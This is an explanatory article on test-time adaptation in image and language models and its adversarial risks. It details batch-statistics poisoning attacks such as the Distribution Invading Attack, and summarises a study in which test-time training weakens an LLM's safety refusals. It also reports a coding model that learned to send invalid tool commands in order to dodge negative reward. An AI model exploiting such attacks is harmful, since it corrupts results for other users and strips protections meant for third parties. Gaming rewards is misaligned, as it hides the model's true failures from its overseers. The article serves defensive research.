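# Adversarial robustness of test-time adaptation and what it means for self-updating language models

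## What it means for a model to change while it is in use

Test-time adaptation is any change that a machine-learning model makes to itself during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Researchers developed it mainly to keep image classifiers accurate when conditions change, and they now apply it to language models too. It creates a security problem because anyone who sends inputs to the model has some influence over how it changes, and on a shared service that influence can affect other people's results.

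Developers traditionally train a model, freeze it and then deploy it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence "train-then-infer". Training sets the values of the model's parameters, also called weights. These values then stay fixed, so nothing one user sends can alter the model that the next user uses.

### Where a frozen model goes wrong

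Freezing a model works as long as the inputs it gets in use resemble its training data. Often they don't, and researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives two road examples. A model may learn the class "car" mostly from sedans and then be given images of trucks. Or it may learn from dry roads that certain surface features mean "safe", and then be given the same features on a wet road. Only the first shift changes the inputs. In the second, the features stay the same but the right answer changes, so a model can't learn about the change from unlabelled inputs.

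Distribution shift can greatly increase a model's error rate. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an error of 8.9% for a frozen 26-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard test of small photographs in ten classes. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports an error of 40.8% for a similar frozen network on the same photographs after they were heavily corrupted with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts. Adapting the network to the corrupted images, without giving it any correct answers, reduced the error to 14.3%.

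That result is the main evidence for adaptation, but adaptation can also make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and had it adapt to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. This happened without any attack, because the model was learning from its own wrong predictions.

### Learning without an answer key

Neural networks usually learn by gradient steps. A loss function L scores how badly the model does on some data, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights θ change. A gradient step moves the weights a short distance the other way:

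θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In ordinary training the loss compares the model's answers with correct ones. A deployed model has no correct answers to compare with, so it needs a loss that it can compute from the input alone.

Sun and colleagues rotated each incoming image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had the network predict the angle. The correct angle is known because the program applied the rotation. Their network has shared early layers and two branches, one for recognising the object and one for predicting the angle. For each test image, they took ten gradient steps on the angle loss, changing only the shared layers, and then used the updated network to predict the object.

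Why should practice at guessing angles help with recognising dogs? For a short step, the change in the main loss is roughly

L_main(θ′) ≈ L_main(θ) − η⟨∇L_main, ∇L_self⟩

where L_self is the angle loss and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If they agree, a step that improves the angle guess also improves recognition. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth, convex losses. Deep networks aren't convex, so the theorem is only a guide, but it also shows where an attacker can get in. The input determines ∇L_self. Someone who chooses the input can look for one whose gradient points the wrong way for the task, and the model will take the step anyway.

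Other losses need even less preparation. A classifier can learn to make its predictions more confident (entropy minimisation) or treat its own answer as correct (a pseudo-label). A language model can train on any text, because each word is the correct prediction from the words before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text. Researchers often report this loss as perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

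### Adaptation, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model can also behave differently because of what it has just read. If a prompt contains ten worked examples, the next answer will probably follow their pattern, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The model does store intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, but Niu and colleagues don't count this as learning, since it is part of running the model normally. Their test is whether information from the input triggers an update to some writable state, which the running system then reuses. Updated weights meet this test, as does a note that an assistant saves to its memory and consults a week later.

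Ordinary fine-tuning and test-time adaptation change a model's weights by the same kind of gradient step, but they differ in who picks the data and when. In fine-tuning, a developer chooses the examples, usually with correct answers attached, and can test the result before anyone relies on it. In an intermediate approach, the developer adapts a trained model to unlabelled data from its new setting before deploying it. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) explains that test-time adaptation drops this intermediate stage, and the model adapts as it answers. The developer therefore loses the natural opportunity to test the adapted model before people use it.

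Terminology varies between papers. Niu and colleagues call the whole family "test-time learning" and keep "adaptation" for methods that deal with distribution shift. The wider sense of "adaptation" is more useful for security, since an attacker has no reason to care why a model is updating itself. Test-time training covers the methods in this family that take gradient steps on a training loss, computed from the test input or from data supplied with it. Some versions for language models let the user supply questions with answers, so the data is not strictly "unlabelled". But no trusted person has checked those answers, so they deserve no more trust than any other input.

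### Four questions about any adapting system

Four questions are enough to describe most adapting systems, and they are close to the design dimensions that Niu and colleagues use.

1. What data does it learn from?
2. What objective does it follow?
3. What does it change?
4. How long does the change last?

An update may use one input, a batch of inputs that the system processes together, or the whole test stream, which is the sequence of inputs an adapting model receives from all users. This choice determines who can influence the update.

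The training objective determines what people can make the model learn, and it can teach the wrong behaviour even without an attacker. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on rewards derived from users' reactions. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Training then pushed the model towards sending invalid commands on tasks where it would probably fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

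An update may change every weight in the model, a small subset of the weights, a stored memory, or an adapter, which is a small set of added weights that the system trains while the main model stays fixed. A larger change can correct larger errors but can also do more damage.

The last question is how persistent an update is, and there are four levels. An update may last for one request, as when a plant-identification app adjusts its weights to a photograph, answers, and then restores the original weights. It may last for one session, as when a writing assistant updates some of its weights while reading a long contract and drops the changes when the user closes the file. It may stay with one user's account, like an assistant's note that the user is vegetarian, which still shapes its recipes a month later. Or it may last for all users. Composer is a borderline example of this last level. Its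 users shape the model that everyone else gets, with a new version as often as every five hours, but the update runs through a separate training loop and Cursor tests each version before release. By the definition of Niu and colleagues, that is probably retraining and not test-time learning.

Whether updates persist is a separate choice from how much data each one uses. The standard method of Sun and colleagues learns from one image and then discards the update. Their online version also learns from one image at a time, but it starts each update from the weights produced by the last. This small difference in code has large security consequences, because a bad input to the online version can affect every later prediction.

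| System | Learns from | Objective | Changes | Lasts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-based test-time training, standard | One image and altered copies of it | Guess the rotation | Shared early layers | One request |
| Rotation-based test-time training, online | Each image in the stream in turn | Guess the rotation | Shared early layers | The rest of the stream |
| Tent | Batches of images | More confident predictions | Normalisation layers | Until the operator resets it |
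| Prompt-based training of a language model | The user's prompt | Predict the prompt's own text | All weights, or an adapter | One request |
| Composer | Users' reactions to its work | Reward derived from those reactions | All weights | All users, until the next version |

### Poisoning a model that is already deployed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples and so damages the resulting model. In an evasion attack, which happens during deployment, the attacker alters an input without changing the model, producing an adversarial example that the model gets wrong. Researchers have done this by putting a few black and white stickers on a road sign.

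Training and deployment are not separate for an adapting model, because its deployment inputs are also its training data. Test-time poisoning means supplying crafted inputs so that the model's adaptation to them harms its later or other outputs. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that the usual attack at deployment, an adversarial example, spoils the answer to the attacker's own input, while poisoned inputs spoil the answers to inputs that other people submit. Test-time poisoning also requires far less access than poisoning a training set, because the attacker only needs to use the service. The attacker can't write the labels, which is a real limitation, but the model derives its training signal from the input, which the attacker controls.

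The damage from an attack can fade. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) degraded the performance of four adaptation methods for images and found that it always recovered eventually, though the drop was large enough to cause a safety incident.

Attacks on adaptation can cause two quite different harms. In one, the attacker degrades the answers that other people get. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) first showed this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, for image classifiers that adapt to one batch at a time. The prediction for each image depends on the other images in its batch, so a few malicious images can change the prediction for someone else's untouched image.

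In the other case, the attacker weakens the model's refusals for their own request. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studied language models that take a few gradient steps before answering and then return to their original weights. A user who influences those steps can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Other users' answers don't get worse, and any victims are the people whom the refusals protected.

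The distinction matters because a safeguard against one harm may not prevent the other. Restoring the original weights after every request stops one user's update from affecting later users, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the model's restrictions loosened for a single answer. It also doesn't fully protect other users whose inputs share a batch with the attacker's, because the harm happens before the reset. When updates persist for all users, the two harms are no longer separate, because anyone who loosens the model's restrictions for themselves also loosens them for everyone else.

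### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

For a frozen model, NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker as one with almost no knowledge who can only send queries, and a grey-box attacker as anything in between. When a model adapts, its weights may change after an attacker learns them. For adapting models, a white-box attacker is therefore one who sees the current model, and a grey-box attacker knows only part of it, typically the architecture and the initial weights. This is realistic when a service starts from a publicly available model. The grey-box attacker also can't work out the model's gradients by querying it repeatedly, as attackers of frozen models do, because each query changes the model.

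Wu and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, such as a malicious insider, who could also read the other images in the batch. Su and colleagues object that such assumptions may overstate the risk, since customers of a cloud service normally see neither the live weights nor each other's queries. White-box tests are the right way to find out whether a weakness exists and how bad the worst case is, which is also why NIST runs them, but they are a poor way to estimate what an outsider with an account could do.

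Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that goal. In Wu and colleagues' targeted attacks, an attempt succeeds when the model gives a chosen image the wrong label that the attacker picked. Su and colleagues count every misclassified image from an ordinary user as a success, so a model that misclassifies 15% of images with no attacker present already has an ASR of 15%.

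Antonelli and colleagues count an attack as successful when a second language model, used as a judge, classifies an answer as fulfilling a harmful request. They emphasise ASR@10, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten sampled answers complies. This is much higher than the rate for single answers. If each answer complied 5% of the time, independently, about 40% of requests would yield at least one compliant answer in ten. A model trained too hard on one prompt can produce broken text that a standard judge misclassifies as compliant. Such outputs inflated the measured ASR by up to 13 percentage points until the researchers screened them out.

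An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, whether or not the model itself adapts. NIST asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks because, it notes, the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector for malicious test-time training, but they doubt that the detector alone would withstand an adaptive attack.

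## How image models adapt to the inputs they receive

The simplest way to adapt an image classifier leaves its learned weights alone and corrects only its sense of what is normal. Convolutional networks pass an image through many channels, each of which responds to some feature, such as an edge or a patch of fur. In many of these networks, a batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel's activation z:

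z′ = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel's activations, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from each batch. After training, the frozen model uses fixed values estimated from the training data.

Those fixed values can become outdated when the inputs change. Suppose a channel's activations had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a dirty lens now halves them all. An activation that should have been 7 becomes 3.5. With the old statistics, the layer computes (3.5 − 5)/2 = −0.75, so an above-average activation is treated as below average. The halved activations have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With these batch statistics, the layer computes (3.5 − 2.5)/1 = 1, the same value it would have produced with a clean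 lens.

Statistics from a small batch are noisy, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended them with the training statistics:

μ = (N/(N + n))·μ_train + (n/(N + n))·μ_test

and likewise for the variance. The batch contains n images, and N sets how many images' worth of trust the old values get. They tested a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five strengths to photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of eight images, and to 50.7% when the network could use all the images with the same corruption.

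The gain disappeared for large networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The method also does not help much with most vision transformers, which normalise each image separately and so have no batch statistics to correct. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove in *MedBN* that a single crafted input can move a batch mean arbitrarily far, which leaves the method open to attack.

### Becoming more confident

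Tent, the 2020 method that cut errors so sharply on corrupted photographs, adds a gradient step to these fresh statistics. It uses entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain. Wang and colleagues chose it because their network's confident predictions were more often right, and because heavier corruption raised the entropy.

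For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It computes new batch statistics in every normalisation layer and makes its predictions.
2. It averages the entropy of those predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step that lowers this average, changing only the scales γ and shifts β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

The step comes after the predictions, so it affects only later batches.

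A case with two classes shows what the step does. Say the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The gap between their logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, is g = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The gradient of the entropy with respect to this gap is

dH/dg = −g·p(1 − p) = −0.847 × 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.178

A step of size 1 therefore widens the gap to 1.025, and the top probability rises to about 0.736. (Tent moves the gap indirectly, through γ and β, but it pushes in the same direction.)

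This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the step is an improvement only if the top class is right. If it is wrong, the step lowers the probability of the right class from 0.3 to 0.264. Tent in effect relies on the model being right more often than not, which is why it did harm on house numbers, where the frozen model was usually wrong.

A second weakness of the objective is that a model can reach zero entropy on a single image by putting all its probability on the class it already scores highest. Wang and colleagues guard against this by having all the images in a batch share parameters, so that the model can't adjust them for each image separately. But a model that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty also has zero entropy. The shared parameters make that solution harder to reach but don't rule it out.

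### Pseudo-labels and practice tasks

Training on pseudo-labels applies the same idea more crudely, by minimising −log p for the model's top class. In the example above, the gradient is −(1 − p) = −0.3, and the same step raises the top probability to 0.759. The update is largest when the two classes are almost tied, which is where pseudo-labels are least reliable and where entropy minimisation produces almost no update. Implementations therefore often skip predictions below a confidence threshold.

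Wang and colleagues found that Tent reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs (CIFAR-10-C) from 40.8% to 14.3%. Of the simpler methods, new batch statistics alone reduced it to 17.3%, and pseudo-labels to 15.7%. So most of Tent's improvement comes from the new statistics, which involve no learning from the model's own answers.

A practice task avoids learning from those answers. Examples include rotation and masked autoencoding, in which the program hides patches of the image and the network fills them in. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the true pixels, which the program knows because it hid them. The developer usually has to train the network on the practice task beforehand, so the method doesn't work with just any existing classifier. Wang and colleagues also warn that too much progress on the practice task can interfere with the real one. In their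 comparison, rotation-based training had an error of 17.5%, no better than new batch statistics.

### Averaging over time: CoTTA

These early tests mostly presented one kind of corruption at a time. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, instead ran through all 15 corruptions in a row without resetting the model. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last, even though no attacker had tampered with the images. The frozen network's error on the last corruption was 41.2%.

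Their remedy, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the model. A "teacher" supplies soft pseudo-labels q, meaning a probability for every class, and a "student" with predictions p learns to match them by minimising −Σ q_c log p_c. The teacher's weights θ′ then move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

With α at its usual value of 0.999, a single bad update hardly changes the teacher. CoTTA has two further safeguards. When the original model's confidence on an image is low, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of that image. After each step, every student weight also has a small chance, 1% in the paper's experiments, of being reset to its original value.

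On CIFAR-10-C, Tent averaged 20.7% error over the whole sequence, slightly worse than new batch statistics alone. Adding the slow teacher reduced this to 18.3%, then adding the altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and finally adding the random restoration reduced it to 16.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, the full method's error on the last corruption was 33.5%.

### Choosing which images to learn from

EATA, from 2022, keeps Tent's objective but learns from fewer images. It skips any image whose prediction has an entropy above a threshold, commonly 0.4 log C for C classes. With two classes the threshold is 0.277, and the 0.7/0.3 prediction, whose entropy is 0.611, contributes nothing. The model would have to be about 92% sure. EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble those it has recently learned from. Finally, it adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters θ₀:

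λ Σ F_i(θ_i − θ₀,i)²

where F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much parameter i matters to the model's existing predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With its entropy filter and penalty, EATA may learn very little. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, reimplemented EATA and found that its accuracy differed from that of new batch statistics by an average of only 0.09 percentage points. They attribute this to the entropy filter, but the penalty also limits how much the model changes, and the averages alone can't separate the two effects.

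SAR, from 2023, combines a similar filter with a different kind of step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes its aim as finding a flat region of the entropy surface. In symbols, it solves

min_θ max_‖δ‖≤ρ H(θ + δ)

so the entropy must stay low even after the worst small change δ to the weights, of size at most ρ. The idea is that one noisy batch then does less damage. SAR also restores the model when its loss collapses, since an entropy close to zero suggests that the model is giving everything the same confident answer. Its developers wanted it to work under harder conditions too, which *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) lists as a shifting mix of classes, batches of one image and several corruptions at once.

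An entropy filter removes uncertain predictions, which aren't always the wrong ones. Confident mistakes get through, and so do many crafted images, because attackers can make the model confident about them.

### Prompts and caches for CLIP

CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies images without a fixed list of classes. One network turns the image into a vector v, and another turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector t_c. The probability of class c is proportional to exp(s·cos(v, t_c)), where cos measures how closely the two vectors align and s is a fixed scale. An adapting system can therefore change other parts of this calculation besides the weights of the two networks.

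Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) treats the words around the class name in the text prompt as adjustable vectors. It makes many altered views of one image, keeps those with low-entropy predictions and averages those predictions. It then takes a gradient step on the vectors to lower the entropy of the average. The changes last for that image only. Because TPT averages the predictions before taking the entropy, the entropy is low only when the predictions are confident and agree across views.

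A training-free method called TDA leaves the phrase alone and builds a cache of earlier images. When the model is confident about an image, TDA stores its vector under the predicted class. A new image's score for that class then becomes roughly

s·cos(v, t_c) + Σ w(v, v_i)

where the sum runs over the stored vectors v_i of class c, and w is larger for more similar images. A separate cache of less certain images lowers the scores of classes that look unlikely. TDA never takes a gradient step, yet its cache lasts through the test stream, so on a shared service one person's images could influence another person's results.

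The gains are modest. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, reran 15 such methods under identical conditions. A CLIP model based on ResNet-50 averaged 55.8% accuracy over ten specialised datasets without adaptation, 57.8% with TPT, 58.1% with TDA and 59.4% with the best method. SigLIP, a related model, averaged 73.9% on the same datasets without adaptation. Most of the single-image methods slightly lowered its accuracy there, although some gained three or four points on datasets related to ImageNet. Sheng and colleagues also found that higher accuracy often came with less trustworthy behaviour, as assessed by measures such as calibration (whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time). More recent work concentrates on speed. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the cache of images with a set of class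 prototypes that accumulate information from the stream.

### Accuracy in 2026

*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) provides the clearest current comparison for ordinary classifiers. The tests used ImageNet-C at its highest strength, shuffled the images and reset the model before each new corruption. These conditions favour adaptation.

| Method | Accuracy | Time per batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
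| Frozen ResNet-50 | 18.2% | 39 ms |
| New batch statistics | 31.7% | 41 ms |
| Tent | 42.9% | 97 ms |
| SAR | 44.1% | 195 ms |
| ETA (EATA without its penalty) | 48.4% | 98 ms |
| CMF | 49.1% | 160 ms |

The same network is 76.1% accurate on clean images, so the best method, CMF, recovers a little over half of the accuracy lost to corruption. The running times in the table also matter. When new batches arrived as fast as the frozen network could handle them, Tent could process only 41% of them. With the missed batches counted as failures, its accuracy was 16.6%, which is worse than not adapting. Using new batch statistics still gave 30.8% accuracy.

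Adaptation can also lower accuracy in some conditions even when it raises the average. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested all 75 combinations of corruption and strength in CIFAR-10-C. At the highest strength, Tent raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. But Tent, EATA and new batch statistics each did worse than the frozen model in six or seven of the 75 combinations. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate and left little to correct.

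### How adaptation fails with no attacker

An adapting model that makes a mistake may train on it, which makes similar mistakes more likely. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) studied how this loop can lead to collapse, which they define as the model's probability of predicting some class falling to zero even though the class still occurs.

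Hoang and colleagues reproduced the process with a classifier simple enough to follow by hand. It sorts numbers drawn from two bell curves, centred on 0 and 2, and keeps an estimated centre for each class. After labelling a batch, it moves each centre 5% of the way towards the average of the numbers it put in that class. The classifier stayed accurate when left alone. The researchers then took 10% of the numbers it had correctly assigned to the upper class and relabelled them as lower. This pulled the lower centre upwards and moved the boundary between the classes, so the classifier began to mislabel more of the upper numbers by itself. Eventually it put every number in the lower class, whose bell curve then had a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, the same as all the data together.

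In practice, such errors can come from the order of the images. A roadside camera may record almost nothing but cars for an hour. If every image in a batch shows a car, the batch mean includes the features that all cars share, and the normalisation layer subtracts them. The model also gets many updates in a row that favour one class. Hoang and colleagues built streams in which a few classes dominated each batch, and methods designed for shuffled images failed immediately. On CIFAR-10-C, where random guessing would give 90% error, EATA's error was 81.6% and CoTTA's 82.2% on the first pass, against 43.5% for the frozen model.

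Other methods cope with correlated streams at first and fail later. Hoang and colleagues ran each model through the same set of corruptions 20 times, much as an outdoor camera is exposed to the same changes of light every day. The table gives error rates. RoTTA learns from a memory balanced across classes, TRIBE uses the original model as an extra reference, and RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 images.

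| Dataset | Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Frozen | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | RoTTA | 24.6% | 38.2% | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | RDumb | 31.1% | 31.9% | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C | PeTTA | 24.3% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 23.0% |
| ImageNet-C | Frozen | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet-C | EATA | 60.4% | 79.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
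| ImageNet-C | TRIBE | 63.6% | 69.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-C | PeTTA | 65.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

By the last visit, RoTTA was labeling almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes. Classes that were already similar in the original model were the most likely to merge. TRIBE is more worrying for anyone running such a system, because it still outperformed the frozen model after ten visits but was almost always wrong by the thirteenth.

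Short tests can therefore miss a collapse entirely. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw none in a stream of 256 batches, but that stream was far shorter than 20 visits. Slow averaging makes the problem harder to spot, because it postpones the failure. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why by writing out the teacher's weights after n steps:

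θ′_n = αⁿθ₀ + (1 − α) Σ αⁿ⁻ⁱθ_i

where θ_i is the student after step i. The original model's share, αⁿ, shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.999 it is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes.

One experiment used CoTTA's matching loss without its other safeguards. On one pass through ImageNet-C, the student's accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, but over 20 passes it averaged only 7.9%. When the teacher's weights were never updated, the student's accuracy was 28.8% on one pass and averaged 31.3% over 20. The student can still adapt in this setup, but its errors can't damage the model that produces its pseudo-labels.

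Hoang and colleagues' method, PeTTA, lets the teacher change but measures how far it has moved. For each class, it compares the current average of the model's internal features with the average from the original training data. As the distance grows, PeTTA slows the teacher's updates and strengthens a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point. It also trains the model to keep its predictions close to the original model's. PeTTA kept errors steady for 20 visits on both datasets, but it requires feature statistics from data like the original training set, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee errors will never accumulate. They see no way to recover a collapsed model except to restore all its original weights.

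## Attacks through shared batch statistics, and robust normalisation

The failures described so far came from models learning from their own mistakes, usually over many batches. An attacker can do harm within a single batch, even if the model's weights never change. Batch normalisation rescales each image's activations using statistics from the whole batch, so anyone who adds images to the batch affects the results for the other images.

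Suppose the benign images in a batch give one channel activations with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker supplies 5% of the batch, and each of those images produces an activation of 20. The batch statistics become

μ = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1

σ² = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20² − 1² = 19.95, so σ ≈ 4.47

Without the attacker, normalisation would leave a benign activation of 1 unchanged. With the attacker, that activation becomes (1 − 1)/4.47 = 0, while a benign 0 becomes −0.22 and a benign 2 becomes 0.22. The attack has moved the typical benign value below zero and removed most of the differences between benign images, which the later layers need.

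An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't have to guess which activations will do harm. Let z′ be a normalised activation, and assume for simplicity that each of the n images has one activation per channel. If the attacker's image i raises its activation z_i slightly, the normalised activation of someone else's image t changes at the rate

∂z′_t/∂z_i = −(1/(nσ))·(1 + z′_t·z′_i)

The 1 in the bracket is the effect through the mean, and the product is the effect through the standard deviation. For a batch of 200 the rate is small, but a network has thousands of channels, and the attacker can trace these effects back to every pixel they control. The formula also contains z′_t, so seeing the victim's image helps the attacker.

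### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues built their 2023 attack, the Distribution Invading Attack, on this dependence. The attacker chooses malicious images X_mal to solve

min over X_mal of ℓ(f(·; θ*(X))), where X = X_mal ∪ X_benign

Here ℓ measures how far the attacker is from their goal, and θ*(X) is the model after adapting to the full batch X. The problem has two levels because adapting the model is itself an optimisation problem (such as lowering entropy) inside the attacker's. To solve it exactly, the attacker would have to rerun the adaptation and differentiate through it after every small change to an image.

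Most adaptation methods take only one short gradient step per batch, which barely changes the weights. Wu and colleagues therefore held the weights fixed in the attacker's calculation and let only the batch statistics respond. Because a direct formula gives those statistics, the attacker solves a single optimisation problem instead of one nested inside another. This shortcut took about a tenth as long as the full calculation and usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. With the weights held fixed, the attacker also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses.

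The choice of ℓ depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, ℓ is low when the model gives one chosen image a particular wrong label. In an indiscriminate attack, it is low when the model does badly on all the benign images. A stealthy targeted attack adds a penalty for errors on the other benign images, so that only the chosen image's predicted label changes. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 from CIFAR-10-C, the stealthy attack still succeeded in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other images fell by about two points.

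All three attacks require access to the model's current weights and every other image in the batch, which Su and colleagues consider unrealistic for an outsider. The indiscriminate and stealthy attacks also use the correct labels of the benign images.

### How many malicious images it takes

Wu and colleagues tested the targeted attack on six adaptation methods, using batches of 200 images with medium-strength corruption. For each trial, they chose a benign image and a wrong label at random, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the image that label. The table gives the range of success rates across the six methods.

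| Malicious images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 57.9–80.8% |
| 10 | 23.2–25.9% | 26.1–46.8% | 92.8–99.5% |
| 20 | 45.7–55.5% | 71.6–93.7% | 100% |
| 40 | 82.9–92.8% | 99.9–100% | – |

The attack's success rate was highest in each range when the model recomputed batch statistics without updating its weights, because the attack is computed as if the weights stay fixed. This approximation becomes less accurate as the weight updates get larger. When Tent took five update steps per batch instead of one, the success rate with five malicious images on ImageNet-C fell from 75.7% to 58.1%, though attacks with 20 malicious images still succeeded every time.

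On ImageNet-C, the indiscriminate attack used 20 malicious images to raise the error rate on benign images from 47.8% to 79.0% for new batch statistics, and from 45.5% to 75.0% for Tent.

Inspecting the images by eye wouldn't reliably stop this. Wu and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to about 3% of its range, which people can hardly see, and still reached almost 100% success on ImageNet-C with 32 malicious images. They also added simulated snow, optimised for the attack, to clean images and hid them among test images with ImageNet-C's ordinary snow. Twenty such images succeeded in 64% of trials when the model used new batch statistics. Attacks also succeeded more often as the corruption got stronger, which is when the model most needs to adapt.

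### Keeping some of the training statistics

Wu and colleagues first tried a more robust base model, trained on adversarial examples. On ImageNet-C, this cut the attack's success rate by about 80% with eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

They also mixed the statistics from training, which the attacker can't change, with those of the batch:

μ = τ·μ_train + (1 − τ)·μ_test

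and did the same for the variance. With τ = 0 the layer uses only the batch, and with τ = 1 it uses only the training values. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two ends, but the formula and the appendix agree.) This is the blend that Schneider and colleagues used to steady small batches. For a batch of 200, τ = 0.6 gives the old statistics as much weight as 300 images.

Suppose the training mean and standard deviation were also 0 and 1. With τ = 0.6, the contaminated batch has a blended mean of 0.4 and a blended standard deviation of 2.93, so a benign activation of 1 becomes 0.20 instead of 0. Blending reduces the attacker's influence on the mean to 40% of what it was, but the attacker can make up for that with more images or more extreme activations.

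Setting τ to 1 would remove the attacker's influence through the statistics, but also most of the benefit of adapting. When Wu and colleagues ran the methods with training statistics alone, accuracy fell by about 15% to 50%, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy on ImageNet-C did not drop much until τ passed 0.6, so they chose that value. An operator who doesn't know what corruption to expect has no equally good way to choose τ.

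For their last defence, they compared the batch statistics of all 53 normalisation layers in a ResNet-50 with and without malicious images. The statistics barely changed in most layers and shifted most in the last few. They therefore used only training statistics in the final layers and the blend everywhere else. On ImageNet-C, this cut the success of 20 malicious images by about 50% for an ordinary model, with almost no loss of accuracy. Against 40 images, a similar setting cut it by only about 20%.

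### Replacing the mean with the median

Blending reduces the attacker's influence on the mean but sets no limit on it. MedBN, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces the mean μ with the median η. The scale is still an average of squared distances, now measured from the median:

ρ² = mean of (z − η)²

Robust normalisation needs no retraining and works with any adaptation method that uses batch normalisation. The argument for it is a theorem about n numbers, m of which an attacker controls.

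**Theorem.** Suppose an attacker chooses m of n numbers and the rest are benign. If m ≥ 1, the attacker can move the mean of all n numbers arbitrarily far from the mean of the benign ones. If m < n/2, the distance between the median of all n numbers and the median of the benign ones has a finite bound that holds whatever values the attacker chooses.

*Proof for the mean.* Let the attacker set each of their m numbers to the benign mean plus L. The overall mean is then mL/n above the benign mean. The attacker can make L, and therefore the shift, as large as they like.

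*Proof for the median.* At most half of the numbers can lie strictly below a median, and at most half strictly above it. Suppose the overall median were larger than every benign number. All n − m benign numbers would then lie below it, but n − m is more than half of n, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that the overall median can't be smaller than every benign number. It therefore lies between the smallest and largest benign numbers, and so does the benign median. The two can't be further apart than the range of the benign numbers. ∎

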